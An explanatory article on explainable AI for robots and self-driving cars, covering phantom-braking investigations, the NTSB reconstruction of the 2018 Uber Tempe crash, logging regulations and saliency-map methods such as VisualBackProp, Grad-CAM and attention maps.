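# Explainable AI for Robots and Self-Driving Cars: Methods, Evidence and Limits

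## How robots and self-driving cars decide, and who needs an explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods for showing people why a machine-learned system produced a particular output. In a robot or a self-driving car, that output is a movement, such as reaching for a cup or changing lane. Neural networks now produce many of these movements. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical values, which a training procedure chooses rather than a programmer. An engineer can inspect every value and still not know why the car slowed down.

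Drivers call it phantom braking when a car travelling at speed on an open road brakes with nothing in front of it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent more than four years investigating such complaints about 2021 and 2022 Teslas, some 695,000 cars. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes the typical complaint as a loss of 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, in many cases in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions. A similar fault in Daimler trucks looks more dangerous. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 347 reports that may involve the trucks braking for no apparent obstruction, 24 of them with a crash and one with a death.

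### From sensors to brakes

The usual design for a self-driving car splits the work into stages. Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and laser measurements into a list of the things around the car and their positions. Prediction estimates where each of them will go next. The planner chooses a route, then a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and finally a trajectory, which is the path, with timing, for the next few seconds. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A household robot can use much the same stages to deal with objects such as cupboards and cups.

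This design is fairly easy to investigate because engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next. An engineer who wants to know why the car braked when the road ahead was clear starts with the object list. If it contains a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead that isn't there, perception failed and the planner responded sensibly to bad information. If the list shows nothing ahead, the engineer checks the prediction (perhaps a car in the next lane seemed about to cut in), then the planner and the controller. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, consider this traceability the main advantage of the modular design. The design's drawback is that errors in early stages pass to later ones and accumulate.

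The workings within each stage are harder to understand. Perception is nearly always a neural network, so the object list shows that the network detected a vehicle but not what in the image caused the detection. Learned prediction models are opaque in the same way. A person can follow the steps of a planner that applies written rules or searches through named manoeuvres, but not those of a neural network planner. Control, often a conventional feedback loop, is usually the easiest stage to explain.

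An end-to-end model replaces separate modules with one network that takes in sensor data and puts out steering commands or a trajectory. Engineers train the whole network towards that final output. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, this design is attractive because every internal step adapts to the driving task, and shared computation makes the system simpler and more efficient. But engineers may no longer have an object list to inspect. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes debugging these models as rounds of collecting new data and retraining, guided mostly by guesswork. Several of the current models it discusses score a set of candidate trajectories and choose among them by score. In such a model, "the car decided to brake" means that a slowing trajectory scored higher than a steady one. An engineer can read the scores, but the values that feed them, a few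 hundred unlabelled numbers for each candidate, are hard to interpret.

### How a policy learns

A policy is a learned rule that maps what a machine senses to what it does. Imitation learning, one of the two main ways to produce a policy, starts from recordings of people driving. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the network to match what the human driver did in the same situation as closely as possible. A more elaborate form, inverse reinforcement learning, first infers what the driver was trying to achieve and then trains a policy to pursue that goal. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that behaviour cloning needs few resources and works well for simple driving but struggles in complex situations. It also has a drawback for anyone who wants an explanation, because the recordings show what the drivers did but not why. For example, if drivers in the data often slowed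 under one bridge because traffic queued beyond it, the network may link the slowing to the bridge's shadow and then brake at shadows where there is no queue.

Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward after each step; training changes the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

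R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. In an invented example, the braking car loses 100 points for a collision and 1 for a hard brake, and its sensor data imply a 3 per cent chance that something is in the road. Driving on loses 3 points on average and braking loses 1, so the better-scoring policy brakes, even though the road is clear 97 times out of 100. The braking then follows from the reward the designers chose, which examining the shadow would not reveal. Simulators also differ from real roads, which Motzkus and Bernhard call a foundational problem. Some recent systems therefore combine the two methods. They learn from recorded drives but also score alternative trajectories for collisions, leaving the drivable area, running traffic lights and lack of progress.

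### What the human still has to do

How urgently a person needs an explanation depends on what the car leaves them to do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines that job for each level of automation from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the car steers, controls its speed, or both, while the driver supervises at all times and intervenes when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the person need not supervise it but must take over in good time when asked. At Levels 4 and 5 anyone in the car is a passenger, and the system must bring the car to a safe stop if something fails. Level 5 systems are not restricted to particular roads or weather. Automatic emergency braking, as in the Daimler trucks, falls outside these levels because it intervenes only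 for a moment.

The Tesla owners who pressed the accelerator to override the braking were doing what Levels 1 and 2 require of drivers. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) suggests that at Level 5, openness about the car's decisions may no longer be critical for safety and may serve mainly trust and comfort. That seems right for passengers but less obviously right for everyone else, since SAE International's scheme still allows for remote assistants at Levels 4 and 5, and crashes will still need to be investigated.

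### One braking car, several questions

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people concerned into end-users, developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers. It also separates three kinds of question: why the car did one thing, why it did not do another, and what it would do in a different situation. Each group would ask these questions about the braking car quite differently.

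An engineer trying to fix a fault needs to know which part of the system produced the brake command and what change would stop it. That explanation can be long and full of sensor readings. An operator is a person who supervises the machine, assists it or may have to take over. At 70 miles per hour, an operator can't use that much detail and needs to know when the car will brake like that again. A driver who has learned that it brakes under bridges in low sun has a better mental model, a working idea of how the machine behaves and why, and can keep a foot near the accelerator. The timing of an explanation matters as much as its content for operators, because takeovers usually last only a few seconds.

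A passenger in a driverless car can do little with a prediction and mainly wants to know whether something is wrong. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed that explanations are needed in near-crashes and emergencies, but agreed less about ordinary driving. Phantom braking falls between these cases because it jolts passengers during otherwise ordinary driving. Later sections cover experiments on whether explanations help passengers and operators.

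Suppose the car behind fails to stop in time. An accident investigator asks what the braking car registered, in what order, and whether it would have braked if one thing had been different. The standard example of a hard case is the "Molly problem", which Omeiza and colleagues take from the International Telecommunication Union. An unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, and there are no witnesses. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a survey of 296 people in which 97 per cent expected the car's software to be aware of the collision. They propose a log that pairs each action with its explanation. Such a log would help an investigator only if its explanations were true, and a raw record of sensor data is a useful check on them.

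A regulator needs to know how often a problem occurs across the whole fleet and how much harm it does. NHTSA closed its Tesla case without publishing a reason for any single braking event. It noted that some behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. It counted the reports, which fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, though it stated that this did not mean it had found no defect to exist. The first global regulation for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, has a similar emphasis. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The duties listed in UN News' *New global rules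 clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) include proof of no unreasonable risk, continuous monitoring and stored safety data. They do not include explaining individual decisions, although an investigator would need the stored data to do so.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

All of these people can receive an explanation that satisfies them but is false. To describe this problem, the field now uses a distinction from research on language technology between faithful and plausible explanations, since an explanation can be either one without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people.

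Suppose the dashboard of the braking car displays "Slowed for a shadow that resembled an obstacle". The message is convincing, partly because complaints to NHTSA also mention shadows. But when engineers replay the recording with the shadow edited out, the car still brakes, and when they edit out an overhead sign instead, it drives on. The message was plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. A printout stating that the car chose the slowing trajectory because internal values 12, 88 and 203 were high may report exactly what happened in the network, but no driver would accept it as a reason. An explanation that names the sign could reasonably be called both faithful and plausible if it is given to someone who has watched both replays.

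*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as persuasiveness, whether or not the model was correct, and therefore treats pursuing it as an ethical issue. An explanation for braking can be plausible even if the car was wrong to brake. "Slowed as a precaution" would sound plausible for almost any phantom braking. The danger is greatest for investigators and courts. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences.

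Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can ask people whether an explanation seems plausible. Nobody can directly observe a network's reasons and compare them with the explanation, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, as with the edited replay. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops and applies such tests for language models, warns that they rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with task and model. The strength of a faithfulness claim therefore depends on the test used to support it.

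### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that engineers apply after training, without changing how the model decides. The alternative is a model that people can read from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that designers should build interpretable models when the stakes are high, because explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice. This is a strong argument for the braking car, since a readable model that does the driving needs no separate explanation that could differ from how it actually decides. It is still unclear whether anyone can build such a model for raw camera images in dense traffic and have it drive as well as an opaque one. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that the automotive community generally sees a trade-off between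 safety and explainability.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, for example that the car braked at this moment because of a particular sign. A global explanation covers the policy, for example that the car tends to brake when a dark horizontal edge crosses its lane at speed. The investigator needs a local explanation, but the regulator and the operator get little from it because they can't predict the next thousand events from one. Global explanations are also rarer. For end-to-end driving, Atakishiyev and colleagues knew of only one among the visual methods they surveyed.

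*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest overview of what researchers have tried. This systematic review covers 84 publications from a database search in September 2023 and identifies five roles for explainable AI. The braking examples below are illustrations.

| Role | How it works | For the braking car | Weakness according to the review |
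|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | The model that decides is itself readable | A search through named manoeuvres shows why "slow down" won | Needs extensive expert knowledge and may not scale to complex driving |
| Interpretable surrogate model | A simpler, readable model approximates the opaque one | A decision tree shows which features of a scene go with braking | Gives no formal safety guarantee, and its match to the original is hard to measure |
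| Interpretable monitoring | A readable model checks the opaque one's output during driving | A rule flags hard braking when the lane ahead is clear | Costs computing time, and too simple a monitor misjudges situations |
| Auxiliary explanations | The system yields extra information along with its decision | A heatmap marks the patch of road that seems to have mattered | Can look plausible and be incorrect |
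| Interpretable safety validation | A readable method generates hostile behaviour by other road users as a test | A simulated car follows closely enough to turn a phantom brake into a crash | Runs too slowly for use on the road, so it serves only before release |

Research covers these roles unevenly. Kuznietsov and colleagues found no end-to-end system that was interpretable by design. Most explanation methods for end-to-end driving were auxiliary, and the reviewers judged the common techniques, including heatmaps, to be inconsistent and not necessarily correct. Only three of the papers on interpretable design included a user study, and none of those on monitoring did. Few papers in the sample covered generative models, which can produce written reasons for their own actions. The reviewers considered these models promising but said their usefulness still had to be verified.

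## The Tempe crash: reconstructing a decision from recorded steps

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator in the driver's seat. To prevent phantom braking, Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second. The software had already wasted more than four seconds before that delay began.

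The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces the car's decisions at intervals as short as a tenth of a second.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of its class and from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary.

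The serious flaw was that the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed, as if the object had just appeared. Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left, and each new classification erased the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a classification lasted for more than one reading, the software had some history to use, but it combined this with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's.

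| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, the laser sensor) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
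| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The planner first responded to the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, with a plan to steer around a stationary object. Three-tenths of a second later that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her that the delay had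 begun.

When the one-second period ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from hitting Herzberg. The software could brake up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and took hold of the steering wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as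 the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

### Why the investigators could read the log

The investigators asked Uber to play back the car's sensor and motion data, and they built this timeline from the output without needing a heatmap or a surrogate model. They could do so because the car's software worked in separate stages, and Uber had stored the named results passed between them, such as "bicycle" or "left through lane".

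The investigators also needed the design rules to interpret the log. An entry that reads "bicycle, stationary" is hard to understand without knowing that the system deletes an object's tracking history when it changes the object's class. A reader who knows the rules can check that each step follows from the one before. The explanation is unusually likely to be faithful, because the planner acted on the same classifications and predicted paths that appear in the log.

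Before hitting Herzberg, the car slowed from 44.8 to 39 miles per hour for a right turn at the next junction, following a plan that the software had generated 3.6 seconds before impact. Without a record of that plan, someone might conclude that the car had slowed for her. Investigators could also check the operator's account against the records. She told them that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which her job involved using to report unusual events, but the tablet's data contained no interaction with her in the last 19 minutes.

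One weakness is that Uber supplied the data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical document behind the timeline, lists an Uber executive and a Volvo director as members of the group that examined the automation. Investigators compared Uber's figures for the car's motion with data from Volvo's control modules and found them consistent. They could not run the same check on how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, the most important part of the log, because Volvo's modules did not record it.

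### What the log left unexplained

The log contains every classification but no reason for any of them. The NTSB gives two explanations, which are hard to reconcile, for why the lidar data yielded "vehicle", then "other", then "bicycle", but never "pedestrian". Its factual chapter attributes the missing classification to the lack of a crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing and to a design that did not account for jaywalking. Its analysis states that the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. That rule would explain a wrong prediction for someone already classified as a pedestrian, but not why the software never classified Herzberg as one.

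The bicycle at Herzberg's side may well explain why the system misclassified her, but the published investigation includes no test of this. A test would mean rerunning the recorded data through the same software with the bicycle removed. Uber instead reran the unaltered data through a version of the software from September 2018. The company reported that this version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version kept the tracking history when an object's class changed, allowed for jaywalking and no longer suppressed braking. According to the NTSB, it also contained other changes, so the result cannot show which of them would have saved her.

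The log also did not record why Uber had chosen this design. The entry at 1.2 seconds records that the system began suppressing braking. Uber told investigators that it used suppression to stop false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. Uber and Volvo likewise had to explain why Volvo's own emergency braking was off. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

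### When one network does everything

If the Uber car had used an end-to-end model, its log would have held the lidar and camera data, a trajectory that continued up the road, and many unlabelled numbers from the network's intermediate calculations. Investigators could not have told from this log whether the network had failed to detect Herzberg or had detected her and treated her as stationary. Engineers would repair these two faults differently.

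Some researchers have tried to recover part of the lost record by training the network to produce readable results on the way to a trajectory. The planner in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021) takes in lidar data and a detailed map. It puts out a list of detected objects with forecasts of their movement, and also a cost map. This is a grid of the positions around the car, with one layer for each moment of the next few seconds, and the number in each cell scores how bad it would be for the car to be there at that moment. The planner then generates candidate trajectories, adds up the cost of the cells that each one passes through, and picks the lowest total:

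C(trajectory) = c_1(x_1, y_1) + c_2(x_2, y_2) + … + c_T(x_T, y_T)

Here (x_t, y_t) is the car's position at step t and c_t is the cost of that cell in the layer for step t. Training adjusts the costs so that the lowest-cost trajectory resembles what a human driver did. A human's path touches only a few cells, so learning from it alone is slow. The designers therefore added accurate detections and forecasts as a second training target, which speeds up learning and also makes the detections readable.

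*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) adapts the idea to cars that have only cameras. It scores a fixed set of template trajectories on a learned cost map and turns the totals into probabilities:

p_i = exp(−C_i) / [exp(−C_1) + exp(−C_2) + … + exp(−C_K)]

K is the number of templates and C_i is the total cost of template i. For example, if driving on, swerving and braking had invented costs of 9, 4 and 2, their probabilities would be about 0.1, 12 and 88 per cent. Training raises the probability of whatever the human driver did, and on the road the car follows the template with the lowest cost.

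A cost map of this kind affects the decision, because the planner chooses by adding up the costs in its cells. An investigator who found low costs along Herzberg's path would know that the fault arose before the final choice. But the map doesn't record what produced each cost, so the investigator couldn't tell from a high number whether it came from a pedestrian, a kerb or a shadow.

The detections have names, but their link to the decision is weaker than the cost map's. In the 2021 planner, both come from the same internal features, but the final scoring uses only the cost map. The two need not agree, so the log could contain a correctly detected pedestrian alongside a cost map that treats her position as safe. Reading the detection as the car's reason for acting would then give a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

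Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) designed the planner in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* to close this gap. Their network predicts which parts of the road each kind of road user will occupy at each coming moment. The planner uses that forecast directly to score possible paths, so it can penalize a path because the forecast puts a pedestrian there. Sadat and colleagues report that, in tests on recorded human driving and in simulation, this readable design imitated people better than the leading planners of the time and produced much safer trajectories.

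To test whether a readable output affects a planner's decision, an engineer can delete the pedestrian from that output, leave everything else unchanged and recalculate the trajectory. If the car would still brake, the pedestrian in the output was not what made it brake. The same test can be applied to CW-Net, a planner that decides through named concepts and is covered in its own section below. Even if a planner passes, the test does not explain why the network forecast a pedestrian in that place, a question that also remained open for Uber's classifier.

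### What the law requires a car to record

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on what an automated car did and who was in control of it. The most detailed recording rules are in a UN regulation adopted in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185, and they have six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object, and it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

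The regulation leaves manufacturers largely free to choose their technology. It puts less weight on pass-fail tests than on the safety case, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. A companion text, the global technical regulation, serves countries with other approval systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft forbids the system to cause a collision but sets no numerical performance requirements and mandates no specific technology. An end-to-end planner would therefore seem acceptable if the manufacturer can make the safety case for it.

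Both texts require a data storage system for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it must record when events occur, such as switching the system on or off, leaving the conditions for which it was designed, and falling back to a safe state. It must also store continuous data on the vehicle's motion and from its sensors around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an amendment proposed in spring 2026 required camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, although the final text changed the recording specifications again. In Tempe, the 7 seconds before the collision would just have covered the first detection of Herzberg.

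TRL, a British transport research organisation, explains in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that investigators could use such data to establish whether the human or the system was responsible at the time, and whether the system followed the correct procedure when it fell back to a safe state. None of the listed items records why the system acted as it did. The list includes no predicted paths and no scores for the trajectories that the planner rejected.

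The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is mostly a framework, with the detail left to later regulations. It allows ministers to make collecting and sharing information a condition of authorising a self-driving vehicle, creates inspectors to investigate incidents, and makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information or give false information. The Act itself does not require a planner to give reasons for its decisions. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

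Article 2(2) of the European Union's AI Act exempts vehicles that fall under the EU's type-approval law from nearly all of the Act, including its logging and transparency duties for high-risk systems. It requires only that future vehicle rules take those duties into account. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not driving. That leaves type approval, whose rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, cover vehicles that work within a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking.

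US federal rules have focused on reporting incidents to NHTSA, which in 2026 sought to renew the reporting scheme for three years with lighter requirements. The agency also asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, partly to consider how it might relate to NHTSA's future rules.

If a car with an end-to-end planner killed someone where the UN rules apply, investigators would probably have images, sensor data and a record of the car's motion. To replay the crash with parts of the scene edited out, they would also need the version of the network that was driving, which is not among the items listed for storage.

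## PilotNet: heatmaps of what a steering network responds to

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a single neural network that engineers at the chip company NVIDIA used to steer a car. NVIDIA later named it PilotNet. The network took in the image from one camera behind the windscreen and output one number, the inverse of the car's turning radius, which was negative for a left turn, positive for a right turn and zero for straight ahead. It did not produce a list of objects that people could read. A separate cruise control handled the speed.

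PilotNet learned by behaviour cloning from about 72 hours of human driving. The engineers added images that looked as if the car had drifted or turned away from its lane, each paired with the steering that would bring it back. On a typical drive near NVIDIA's office in New Jersey, the network steered for about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Its training data had no labels for lane markings or kerbs. To find out which parts of the image influenced the steering, the engineers built a method that draws a saliency map, a heatmap over the input image marking the regions to which a model's output is judged most sensitive.

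PilotNet is now an old design. It began with about 250,000 adjustable values, which is tiny for a neural network today. By 2020 it produced trajectories instead of a steering number and averaged about 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) classes networks of this type as action-only models, because they go straight from sensor data to an action. Other end-to-end models also learn perception tasks, and many recent ones handle language as well as images. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) covers how to run reasoning models with the computing power and response time available in a car. PilotNet is still a good place to learn how heatmaps work, because the original version's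 output was a single number and its makers checked their heatmaps against it.

### VisualBackProp, step by step

Five of PilotNet's layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers called activations. An activation is high where the filter's pattern occurs. Deeper layers combine the patterns found by earlier ones and produce coarser feature maps. The final three layers turn the last feature maps into the steering number.

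Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, start from the assumption that irrelevant detail drops out as the data move deeper into the network. The last feature maps should then contain mostly relevant information, but they are too coarse to show exactly where it came from. The early maps are sharp but cluttered. VisualBackProp combines the two:

1. Run the network on an image as usual and keep the feature maps from every convolutional layer, with negative values set to zero.
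2. Average the feature maps within each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
3. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid before it.
4. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
5. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next grid, and continue until it is the size of the input image.
6. Rescale the values to between 0 and 1 and lay them over the image.

A region stays bright only if it is active in every layer. Suppose a lane marking has average activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in three layers, and a crack in the asphalt has 0.9, 0.1 and 0 (the numbers are invented). The marking scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, while the crack scores 0 and disappears. In general, the value for a pixel X is

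V(X) = c · X · Σ (a_1 · a_2 · … · a_L)

The sum runs over every path from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, a_1 to a_L are the activations along a path, and c is a constant.

Computing the heatmap took 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that produced similar pictures. This was fast enough for a moving car, and NVIDIA showed the heatmap on a monitor inside its test vehicle. The heatmaps looked sensible. They highlighted lane markings or, where there were none, the lower edges of parked cars or the border of the grass. They did not highlight the lines of a crosswalk that ran across the direction of travel.

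VisualBackProp's calculation stops at the last convolutional layer, so the heatmap would stay the same even if an engineer replaced the three layers after it with ones that always turned the car left. The formula also omits the learned weights, which determine how strongly each unit raises or lowers the next one's activation. Bojarski and colleagues argue that this omission matters little when the filters are small. Even if they are right, VisualBackProp only estimates how much each pixel contributes to the last feature maps, and linking those contributions to the steering requires separate evidence.

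### Gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion

Other methods start from the output itself. The simplest asks how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, developed it for networks that classify photographs, but it works equally well for a steering number s. Close to a particular image I_0, a straight-line formula approximates the network:

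s(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂s/∂I at I_0

The derivative w has one entry for each pixel, and the heatmap shows the size of that entry, or the largest of the three colour entries if the image is in colour. The brighter a pixel is in the heatmap, the more a small change to it moves the output. A single backward pass, the same procedure that training uses, computes all the derivatives. The formula holds only for small changes. It can show that brightening part of a lane marking by 1 per cent would alter the steering, but that is poor evidence of what would happen if the marking were missing.

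Gradient maps also tend to look noisy, and cleaning them up can remove the information that matters. Nie and Zhang (2018) found that two popular methods that produce cleaner maps gave almost the same map whichever class they were supposed to explain (*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*). The section on the Breakout experiments describes other tests that some saliency methods have failed.

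Grad-CAM applies the gradient to whole feature maps instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, because its maps represent large patterns such as parts of objects but still record where they are. For each feature map A^k, the method averages the derivative of the output y over all Z positions in the grid, which gives that map a weight:

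α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

L = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A^k)

The heatmap therefore highlights places where a pattern is present and more of it would raise the output. It is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe. Setting negative totals to zero makes sense for a class such as "dog", where the viewer wants the evidence in favour. With PilotNet's steering output, it would leave only the regions that push the car to the right, and an engineer would have to reverse the output's sign to see what pushes it left.

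Occlusion needs no derivatives at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. The importance of a region R is the difference that covering it makes:

importance(R) = f(image) − f(image with R covered)

In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face. Occlusion is slow because the network has to run again for each position of the square. The grey square also makes the images unlike any the network learned from. The section on edited street scenes covers more realistic changes.

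Another of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a car with writing on it. The strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the writing, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel. VisualBackProp ranks regions by how active they are, so it could easily have highlighted the writing instead of the wheel.

### Shifting the highlighted pixels

NVIDIA's engineers tested whether the regions they had highlighted controlled the steering. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) divided each image into two parts. One part contained every pixel whose VisualBackProp value was above a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin around those pixels, and the other contained the background. They then shifted only the highlighted part, only the background, or the whole image sideways, and recorded how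 much the network's steering output changed each time.

Sliding parts of the image is a good test for a lane-keeping network because, when the whole image moves, the car appears to have drifted and the network should steer back. If the network steers by the highlighted objects, moving them alone should have nearly the same effect. Across 200 images, the median steering change from moving only these objects was nearly as large as from moving the whole image, and it grew linearly with the size of the shift. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect. Bojarski and colleagues published these results as curves, without percentages.

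This test is much better evidence than a picture that looks sensible, because it measures the steering itself and so covers the final layers that VisualBackProp leaves out. It is still lenient. Early versions of PilotNet used images 209 pixels wide and 65 high, and if the engineers applied the 30-pixel margin at that size, the "highlighted" part may have covered most of the road. They also didn't try other ways of choosing pixels. A simple program that marks every strong edge in the lower half of the image might have passed too, since lane markings and kerbs are strong edges. The test supports the claim that the important pixels were somewhere inside the highlighted part, but it is weaker evidence that every highlighted object mattered.

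### Attention maps and the regions that did nothing

Kim and Canny (2017) tested highlighted regions one at a time in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, where the heatmap comes from an attention mechanism inside the steering network. The network divides the image into a grid of 10 by 20 locations and computes a score for each one from its visual features and a memory of earlier frames. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the exponential formula that *Lift, Splat, Shoot* applies to trajectory costs, except that here a higher score gives a larger weight. It then multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight before it works out the steering. A dark area on the attention map has a weight near zero, so its features can contribute almost nothing at that stage. A bright area is harder to interpret, because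 its features passed through to later layers that may have ignored them. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The network has to let those areas through before it can establish that they contain no sign.

To find which areas affected the steering prediction, they scattered 500 points over the image, with more points where attention was high, and grouped the points into clusters. They drew an outline around each cluster, set all the pixels inside it to zero, and checked whether the prediction got worse. If it didn't, they removed the region from the heatmap. In highway and city driving recorded by the company Comma.ai, 62 per cent of the attended regions had no significant effect on the prediction. In highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre, the figure was 58 per cent.

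The attention mechanism had little effect on accuracy. On the Comma.ai test recordings, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it. With attention, the error was slightly lower on the Hyundai recordings and slightly higher on the Udacity recordings. These errors were measured on recorded video, where a bad prediction never takes the car off course, so they are only a rough guide to how well the networks would drive.

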